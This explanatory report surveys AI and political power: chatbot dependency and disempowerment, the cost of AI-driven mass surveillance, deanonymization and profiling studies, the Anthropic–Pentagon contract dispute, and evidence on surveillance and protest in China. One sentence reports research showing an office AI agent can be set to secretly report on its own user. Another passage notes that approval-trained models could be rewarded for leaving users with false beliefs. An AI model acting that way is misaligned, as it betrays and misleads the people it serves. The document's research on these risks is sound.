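*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really hers, or with actions that did not fit her values. In one political example, a resident who wants to protect a local forest asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment fails to express her position.

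Under their definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to understand the world or act on her values. Losing the ability to judge a politician's claim would count, but losing the ability to navigate by the stars would not if the person has GPS.

The team used AI to sort the conversations so that no person had to read private chats. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm. For false beliefs, a conversation would be rated mild if the AI let a wrong statistic pass, and severe if it confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. For value judgements, the severe rating applied when the user routinely relied on the AI for moral decisions. For actions, it applied when the user handed over many decisions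 in several areas of life.

More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a generous test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "severe" counts as agreeing with a rating of "moderate". Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message the AI had written and immediately regretting it. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. The figures for actual harm are probably underestimates, since a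 user who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

A low rate per conversation can still mean that a fair number of people are affected. If conversations with severe potential for false beliefs were spread evenly across users, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a one in five chance of having at least one. But a small group of troubled users may account for many of them. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it cannot show how these conversations are distributed among users.

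About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with about 5% of those on society and culture and under 1% of those on software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for dependency. In severe cases of dependency, people asked Claude about almost everything before doing it, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. In roughly a quarter of the moderate and severe cases, users seemed to have lost or rejected other sources of support.

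In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for every kind of harm. The share was below average when people had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its AI only to win approval would therefore encourage the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies much.

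Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been becoming more dependent, or a different sort of user may have started leaving ratings.

### Governments and parties

There is much less evidence about institutions. Sharma and colleagues cite a report that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. An MP who lost access could presumably go back to writing them, or ask an aide to, so this is reliance and not yet dependency. To establish dependency, researchers would need to find a ministry or party whose AI supplier had withdrawn its service or sharply raised the price, and see whether the staff could carry on without it.

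There are still reasons to expect dependence on AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI will outcompete people working alone well before AI can replace people entirely. A political party that used AI to write its leaflets much faster would be reluctant to stop, even if the leaflets drifted away from what its members believed. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) goes further and compares humanity's future to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them in their own interest. Krook expects institutions to resist human judgement once AI makes better decisions.

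Krook's argument is a prediction without data, and it assumes AI that is smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. Much weaker systems could make institutions dependent, as in the benefits office that laid off the staff who knew the rules.

### How voters use chatbots

In an AP-NORC poll before the November 2026 US midterm elections, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter who had dozens of local contests to decide, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first. She then asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her work out strategic options, and it sent her links to voter guides. Taylor chose the criteria herself and got help with the research, so she was hardly dependent on Claude.

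Some other chatbots do recommend candidates. *Présidentielle 2027* (Mendès France, 2026) asked eleven chatbots, 5,005 times in total, who would be the best candidate for France in 2027, and told them to give a name. About half the answers named someone. Six of the models did so more than 80% of the time, while the other five, including Claude and Google's Gemini, refused or avoided the question. A voter who wanted to be told whom to vote for could therefore easily find a chatbot that would do it.

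Most people seem to want information and practical help from AI. Nearly half the French use ChatGPT at least occasionally, mainly to look things up, according to the think tank Terra Nova (2026). In Ipsos BVA's *IA & Politique* (2026), French respondents were most interested in using AI to find out what parties and candidates proposed. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified real conversations about politics and government, and found that looking for information, writing and dealing with documents made up 89.5% of users' requests. Much of this was paperwork for public programmes. Citizens may therefore come to depend on AI to claim benefits before they depend on it to choose a party.

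Reliance on chatbots is riskier when they get the facts wrong. NPR reported in November 2026 on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers. Someone who is given the wrong registration deadline and doesn't check it could miss the chance to vote, so the experiments on unchecked answers are more relevant here than those on attachment.

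Chatbots can teach people something about political issues. In the experiment Page cites, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, chatbots did about as well as web search. Users of a voting-advice chatbot described in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better after using it, but this was their own impression, and people who already liked AI were the most likely to report it.

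### Does reliance make people less independent?

Several writers think dependency would weaken people as citizens. *Polistemics* (2026) argues that because votes express beliefs, someone who cannot form and revise beliefs independently cannot act independently in politics. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), people who let AI form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and reason less well for themselves. In *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about students, who they fear will become easier to mislead.

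These arguments are plausible, but they tend to compare the AI user with a citizen who works everything out alone, which few people do. Voters have always taken opinions from parties, newspapers and relatives, so the effect of AI depends on what it replaces. Someone who used to vote as her father told her to and now asks a chatbot may be no less independent than before, and she might be better informed. It is also unclear whether people who give up sooner on fractions will do the same when judging a budget.

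No study yet shows that reliance on AI reduces political independence over years. The longest trials described here had people use a chatbot for four weeks, and none tested whether participants became worse at thinking about politics. A convincing study would randomly assign people different amounts of access to AI, follow them for several years, and occasionally take the AI away. Researchers could then see whether heavy users could still explain their views, notice a slanted summary and disagree with the assistant's suggestions. Such a study will become harder to run as it gets harder to find people who don't already use AI.

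### Rules on AI companions

Lawmakers have focused on emotional dependency. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires providers to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires providers to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for AI that imitates a human personality. The draft required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and barred them from designing the AI to addict users or replace human company.

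Reminders may not achieve much, because the warm versions of the AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial made participants more attached even though, on average, they still saw it as more of a tool than a friend. Restrictions on design, like those in the Chinese draft, address the cause more directly, but regulators would have to decide how much warmth to allow. None of these measures would do much for an adult who has stopped checking what her assistant tells her, or for a government office that cannot replace its supplier.

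## What does AI add to the power to watch people?

AI changes surveillance most by interpreting data, which used to need more people than any other part of the work. Long before chatbots existed, phones, banks and websites recorded more about people than anyone could read. Storing a message costs almost nothing, but until recently somebody had to read it to work out whether the writer was planning a strike. Keyword searches were of limited help, because a search for "strike" also finds messages about bowling. A language model can use the context to work out what a message means and write a note on it.

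### The cost of reading a million people's messages

Suppose someone sends and receives 100 messages a day, averaging 20 words each. That comes to 730,000 words a year. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute would need about 49 hours to read them all. At $30 an hour, including overheads, that would cost about $1,460.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to judge whether a person or an AI had written each text in a large set, and to explain each verdict. At OpenAI's standard prices, this cost $27 per 1,000 texts, which averaged 751 words each. At the same rate, reading a year of one person's messages would cost about $26. Looking for political opinions is a different task, so it could cost somewhat more or less.

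| Whose messages | Analysts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 49 hours, $1,460 | $26 |
| A million people | 27,000 full-time staff, $1.46 billion | $26 million |
| 16 million people, the population of East Germany | 430,000 full-time staff, $23 billion | $420 million |

The staff numbers assume that an analyst works 1,800 hours a year. A rich state could probably find $1.46 billion, but it would have more trouble finding 27,000 people willing to read their neighbours' messages and keep quiet about it. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, agrees with Amodei that AI could remove the need for loyal staff. Barak thinks existing models could arguably already do much of a tax authority's work. Its leaders could then order audits of their political enemies, and even a well-behaved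 AI agent might not realise why it had been told to audit a particular person.

The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages, building the system and acting on the results. False alarms could make acting on them a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 of the million people belong to a banned group, and the model flags 90% of them along with 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 members and 9,990 other people, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. But if checking each flagged person took ten hours, about 60 investigators could check them all in a year. The need for human staff would still limit surveillance, but far less than a need for 27,000 analysts would. A government willing to punish innocent people could manage without most of the 60 investigators.

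### Inferring what people never said

Speech recognition software can turn phone calls and other recordings into text, and a language model can then summarize a year of transcripts in a page. The summary can contain errors from either step. If the model mistakes a joke for a threat, an official who reads only the summary can't detect the mistake.

Models can also infer opinions that people haven't stated. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, posts by Americans whose party was already known or could be inferred from the forums they used. From posts outside the politics category, GPT-4o scored 0.80 at telling Republicans from Democrats on Reddit and 0.69 on the debating site Debate.org. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both false labels and missed ones. Random guessing would score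 about 0.5.

Posts about religion generally revealed more about the writer's politics than posts about sport or music. Some useful clues were words like "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", which have become associated with one side although they are not political in themselves. The Reddit users were probably easier to classify than most people, because Lee and colleagues chose those whose comments were popular in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats. The result provides little evidence about how well the method works on people with weak or mixed political views, whom a campaign or a government might most want to understand.

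Chatbot conversations are similarly revealing. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, education or habits. The researchers removed messages in which users stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, then used Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to infer such traits for the remaining 1,057 users. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

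Votes were harder to infer. The model scored 0.52 at identifying how 212 of the Indian users had voted in the 2024 general election. That was a little better than its score from their Google searches (0.46), but far too low for anyone to treat a single prediction as fact.

Many of the errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to infer that users who asked technical questions were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It classed 165 of the 360 women as men and did not correctly place anyone aged 45 or over. A newer model might do better, but an average score can hide errors that fall mostly on particular groups. A Nigerian woman who writes software is harder to profile correctly, which protects her privacy but makes her more likely to be harmed by a false conclusion.

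Even the advertisements people see reveal something about them. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model identified people's party preference from the ads alone about 42% of the time, well above simple baselines. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of the personal attributes it tried to infer. The researchers invented the 240 conversations it was tested on, so real ones might give different results.

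### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can single out a person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, recall Latanya Sweeney's finding that the combination of postcode, date of birth and gender was unique for 87% of Americans. Researchers later matched anonymous film ratings from Netflix to public profiles on another site. These methods needed structured data. Identifying someone from ordinary comments might have taken a skilled investigator hours per account.

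Lermen and colleagues had AI agents do that work. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web access correctly named 67% of them, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, so the researchers warn that most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

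A test that relied only on people's opinions of films was much less successful. The researchers tried to match users across different Reddit film forums. When they required 99% of matches to be right, they found only 2.8% of the users. They found more when they accepted more errors, especially among users who had mentioned many films. When 90% of matches had to be right, they found 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

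The newest models can sometimes recognise a writer without searching the web. Desai and colleagues gave them a single text and asked who had written it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for those with no earlier posts there in that time. A Reddit username is usually a pseudonym, so an investigator would still have to connect it to a person. But the model also identified the reviewer by real name for 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews of scientific papers.

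Fable 5.2's confidence scores make it more useful because they help a user decide which answers to trust. On recent public texts, answers with at least 25% confidence were right 87% of the time, so a user could discard the rest. The model does best with people whose writing was probably in its training data, so columnists and prolific campaigners are much more exposed than someone who posts twice a year. Deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models.

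Some people send their questions to an AI company through a service that removes their name and internet address. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company could still recognise former customers by comparing the new chats with their old ones. The company could link at least one chat to the right person for 50–75% of a group of about 30 software developers, but for at most about 10% of ordinary chatbot users.

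The researchers got those results by allowing the method to wrongly identify up to 10% of people who had never been customers. Given 1,000 former customers and 1,000 strangers, all ordinary users, it might identify 100 former customers correctly and 100 strangers wrongly. That accuracy might be good enough for choosing advertisements, but it would be a poor basis for an arrest.

### Joining databases

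In the Indian group studied by Zaman and Garimella, ChatGPT histories were the best guide to age, education and voting, while search histories were better for religion and income. An organisation that held both could build a fuller profile than it could from either alone.

Computers could already compare structured records such as phone locations and card payments. A language model can also extract details from ordinary text, which used to take a human reader, and a computer can then compare those details with the other records. For example, a warehouse worker might complain anonymously about her employer on a forum and mention that she works nights and has a child with asthma. Phone location data show who is at the warehouse at 3 a.m., and card payments show which of those people buy inhalers. None of these records identifies her on its own, but together they might leave only one or two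 candidates.

Governments already hold much of this material, because people provide it when they pay tax, see a doctor or claim benefits. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that governments use, from the United States to China. They expected the dangerous features to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found similar ones in both. These included the reuse of administrative data for policing or political punishment, and formal human oversight that staff ignored in practice.

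### Agents and chat logs

AI agents can increase how much information anyone can collect about people, as well as how much of it they can interpret. A phone company has records of whom its customers call. An agent with standing access may be able to read a user's mail, open their files and see their screen, and it can keep an ongoing record of their plans in its memory. Users also tell the agent why they are doing things. A bank record might show a payment to a lawyer, but a client who is getting divorced will probably say so when asking an assistant to draft a letter to that lawyer.

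Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI Snitches Get Glitches* that whoever controls an office AI agent can set it to report on its user, though they knew of no real-world cases.

A more familiar risk is that someone with legal power demands the records. Pham and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that if a user's most sensitive chats became relevant to a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that". Courts have also ordered companies to retain chat logs, according to Zaman and Garimella. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* reports that police have obtained warrants for recordings from Amazon's Echo speakers, including some made when nobody was talking to the device. An employer may not need a court order to get the records, because it often controls the accounts its staff use.

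Ordinary police work, such as getting a warrant for one suspect's chats, becomes mass surveillance when an authority can demand everyone's logs and have software read them. The most reliable protection is for the company not to have the logs, either because it deletes them or because the assistant runs on the user's own device. But an assistant with no record of earlier conversations is less useful, and the most capable models are too large to run on a phone.

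### What governments have done

There is more evidence about what AI can do for surveillance than about how governments use it. One documented American case is "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that Axios reported in March 2025. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI was meant to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for terrorism after Hamas's attack on Israel. The Bulletin's account establishes the programme's purpose, but doesn't give the number of students the software flagged, how often it was wrong, or how closely officials checked its results. Those details matter because a post that condemns a war can use many of the same words as one that praises a terrorist group.

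China's best-known system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in the Xinjiang region and which Sania and colleagues include in their comparison. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that it directed officers towards people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. The platform is older than ChatGPT, so a state can automatically flag people as suspicious without language models. Language models would mainly let a state do the same based on what people write and say.

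AI companies have disclosed some attempts to use their products for surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with software to monitor social media for protests against the Chinese government. The users' sales material described Chinese authorities as the customers. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user who wanted help planning a tool to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang. Neither disclosure establishes that police used such a tool. Companies also see only what happens on their own services, so they can't see how a government uses a model it has downloaded and runs itself.

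Ordinary safeguards may miss many requests for help with surveillance. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), researchers made 55 direct requests of this kind, and ChatGPT complied with 33. Many such requests look like routine engineering, and a model usually can't distinguish a camera network for a car park from one for tracking dissidents.

The other systems Sania and colleagues compared include number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, and Sfera, a Russian facial-recognition system. They relied on public documents in English and chose systems that had enough of them, so their comparison can show which features make abuse easier but not how common such systems are. Whether being watched makes people less willing to protest or speak is a separate empirical question.

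### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned several kinds of surveillance since February 2025. Nobody may build a facial-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

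The Act also forbids using biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort people by political opinion. That ban does not cover inferences from what people write, which is the kind Lee and colleagues tested. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out some of the agencies with the strongest interest in surveillance.

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people rights over their personal data. Zaman and Garimella, drawing on work by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argue that it does far less about what software infers from that data. If they are right, a user might be able to get a copy of her chats from a company but not challenge its guess about how she votes.

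American law has a different gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar information, gathered from apps, to anyone who pays. The Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy it. Barak describes such purchases as a way for governments to "launder" surveillance. The gap mattered less when agencies lacked the staff to read what they bought. Rules about how the government obtains data do little to protect people if the sensitive facts emerge only when software analyses the data.

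### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That gap was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. Anthropic's contract barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Oman Observer's *The future we feared is already here*, talks collapsed over a clause on analysing bulk commercial data. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, cites reporting in The Atlantic that this data could have included Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches.

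The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that the Pentagon argued law and military policy already covered the restrictions Anthropic wanted. The law professor Michael Dorf writes on Justia's Verdict that mass surveillance may already violate the Constitution, but that Anthropic still had good reason to want the limits in writing. One practical reason is that a contract can forbid a use before any court has ruled on it.

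Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, and officials then ordered it removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic sued, arguing among other things that the government was punishing it for its views.

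On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that Hegseth had stayed within his powers under procurement law and the Constitution. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had also sued in a federal court in California under a different law.

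The appeals court was deciding whether the department could exclude a supplier, so its ruling does not settle whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought about Americans. But companies can see from the ruling that they can lose government business by insisting on limits on such use.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Barak says it rules out domestic mass surveillance, including through commercially available data, and that for now OpenAI will not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. The agreement does not cover the FBI or the immigration authorities. Barak also thinks its wording matters less than whether OpenAI can detect violations, which will be difficult in classified work. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI accepted a clause allowing all lawful uses.

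Limits on domestic surveillance protect only people in the United States and, as Kristina Irion points out in IViR's *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, leave everyone else a legitimate target. Contracts also bind only governments that need a company's permission to use its AI. The model that Zaman and Garimella used to profile ChatGPT users is free to download, so a state with its own computers could run it, or a better one, without that permission.

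## Does digital surveillance change political behaviour?

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces protest comes from China, where local police bought facial-recognition software on a large scale in the 2010s. Evidence from democracies mostly concerns smaller changes, such as whether people stop reading about terrorism online. Almost all of this research is about cameras and internet monitoring, and none of the studies described here tested how people behave when a government might read what they tell an AI agent.

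### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database of news reports to find 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, ranging from demonstrations to threats of a boycott. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts and picked out 28,023 that police and other security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

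When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer people a year later, and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs. This gives some support to Amodei's prediction that AI will let rulers manage with fewer helpers.

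Police buy facial recognition software where there is unrest, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using variation in the weather. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular prefecture join in, and police cannot control thunderstorms. The researchers could therefore test whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more police AI than in others.

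Good protest weather raised unrest less where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation (SD) improvement in the weather for protesting raised unrest by 0.92 SD. With one SD more AI, the same improvement raised it by 0.69 SD, about a quarter less. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the researchers estimate the reduction at about half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that identifying people matters more than filming them.

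The result is less certain than it may look from those figures. The estimate for AI alone was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions of the analysis, and only at the looser 10% level in the other two. Although the weather was effectively random, the amount of AI was not, so prefectures with more of it may have been better at preventing protest for some other reason. Beraja and colleagues checked this by looking at AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, which had a much smaller effect (0.04 SD instead of 0.23) that could have been due to chance. But if the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap between them is only about one and a half times its standard error, so the check is not decisive.

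The study also measures unrest that reached the news. The researchers argue that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats. Their data end in 2020, two years before protests against covid restrictions spread across China despite widespread camera surveillance.

The contracts helped the firms too. Within two years of winning a first security contract in a prefecture with above-median recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract, in a prefecture with similar unrest, came from another part of government, a large difference given how few of these firms export.

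Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other: unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases improve the technology, and the technology then suppresses unrest. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### More arrests, less welfare

Surveillance can also change how a government treats its citizens. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, notes that dictators usually can't tell which citizens are committed opponents, so they spend money on welfare and public services for everyone to give moderate critics less reason to join those opponents. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than spending on everyone.

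Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system whose first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 others finished later. After 2005, counties in the early prefectures spent 11.6% more on public security than the comparison counties, or 3.6% more under a method that tends to underestimate the effect. These budgets excluded most of the system's own cost.

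The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves. In these counties, police detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than elsewhere. The average county had only 0.13, so the number of prisoners nearly doubled. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or people may have learned to hide, but it is not possible to tell which from the data.

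In counties where the first phase was complete, welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county and security spending by about 29 million yuan more. Counties with cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, but their numbers of welfare centres and schoolchildren did not change noticeably.

Grain output was also 4.7% lower in the camera counties, which Xu treats as a sign of less government support for farming. It could instead mean that those counties were turning farmland into suburbs, although Xu adjusted for the size of local farming and industry. The figures on arrests and security spending are therefore stronger evidence for the theory than the grain output figure.

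If Xu is right, surveillance can harm even citizens who never protest, because a government that knows more about who might rebel has less reason to keep other citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues predict something similar for a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour.

### Do people hold back when they think someone is watching?

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was monitoring. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Views fell by about 20% after the disclosures. They had been rising beforehand and kept falling afterwards, which suggests that the effect lasted for at least a year. The fall is consistent with a chilling effect, in which surveillance deters people from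 lawful activity such as reading about the Taliban. But the comparison rests on a single event, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar change in Google searches in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. After June 2013, people in the United States and other countries made fewer searches that they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Neither study could follow individuals, so some people may have switched to a more private browser instead of losing interest in the subject.

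Experiments can isolate the effect of feeling watched, but usually only over a few minutes. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants that the government monitors the internet, then asked everyone whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to express a view they thought was unpopular, but mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. The people who censor themselves may therefore be the same people who accept surveillance, so a chilling effect can occur within a surveillance culture.

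Weak reminders of being watched may not change behaviour. In a British experiment from 2006, people put nearly three times as much money in an office honesty box when a picture of eyes hung above it. Later attempts to produce similar effects often failed, and in 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the available experiments and found that pictures of eyes did not make people more generous. These experiments did not test political speech, but the results are a reason to be cautious about small experiments that use a brief cue in place of real surveillance.

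Evidence from China addresses political behaviour more directly. Xu's *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020) describes an experiment with more than 500 students at two universities. Digital surveillance and surveillance by human agents both deterred civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to damage students' trust in one another or in the regime. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) adds that Xu checked the result against a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. If the finding holds generally, a government that replaces informers with software can deter civic participation just as well, with less risk of losing people's trust.

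The effect may not last. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules partly because they watch themselves and one another. Over time, though, people get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. A driver who has passed a new camera a hundred times without a fine may start speeding again. Political activists who have seen colleagues arrested may have less reason to relax.

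These results may not carry over to AI assistants. People tell chatbots a lot, but the users Zaman and Garimella studied had agreed to donate their histories, and nobody knows what they had avoided typing. People lose little by avoiding a Wikipedia page, but someone who hides her asylum application from an assistant loses its help with the form. That could make people more open with an assistant than with a search engine, at least until they hear of someone arrested because of a chat log. Researchers could test whether the results carry over by telling a random half of an assistant's users that courts can demand their logs, then counting the political questions each group asks.

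### Approval, resignation and not noticing

Many people approve of surveillance, especially in China. In *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel surveyed internet users in four countries about facial recognition. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between. People who fear the government may hide their objections from pollsters, so the Chinese figure could be too high.

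Chinese approval also depends on what people know. Social credit systems reward or punish citizens and companies for their conduct. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), by Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, reports an experiment in which students supported these systems less after learning that the government could use them for repression. Some of the original support therefore came from not knowing this, and a government that controls the news can keep people from finding out for longer.

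In the United States, resignation seems more common than approval. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed 1,506 Americans for *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015). They classed 58% as resigned because they wanted control over what marketers learned about them but had accepted that they had little. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans were worried about how the government uses their data, and 61% doubted that anything they did to protect their privacy would make much difference.

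Many people also don't know what is being collected. In the same Pew survey, 67% said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data. Xu points out that in digital surveillance no human agent intrudes on anyone's private life, which makes it easier to overlook.

These surveys suggest that resignation and ignorance belong on Lyon's list of reasons for compliance. The reasons matter politically because people who approve of monitoring will vote to keep it, while resigned people might support a law against it if they thought it would work, and people who haven't noticed it might object once they do. Most people in all these countries live with surveillance, but no majority endorses it.

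### How fear spoils a ruler's information

Fear may also make a ruler less secure, because frightened citizens hide what they think. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, trace this idea to the economist Ronald Wintrobe, who argued that repression deprives a ruler of information about discontent. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang extends the argument to AI systems, which have to learn what dissent looks like from examples that people provide less often the more a state represses them.

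According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Yang tested this on censorship by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese company had used to detect political sensitivity. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang reports that AI was less accurate at censoring where there had been more censorship and repression. The problem was worse in a crisis, when people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves.

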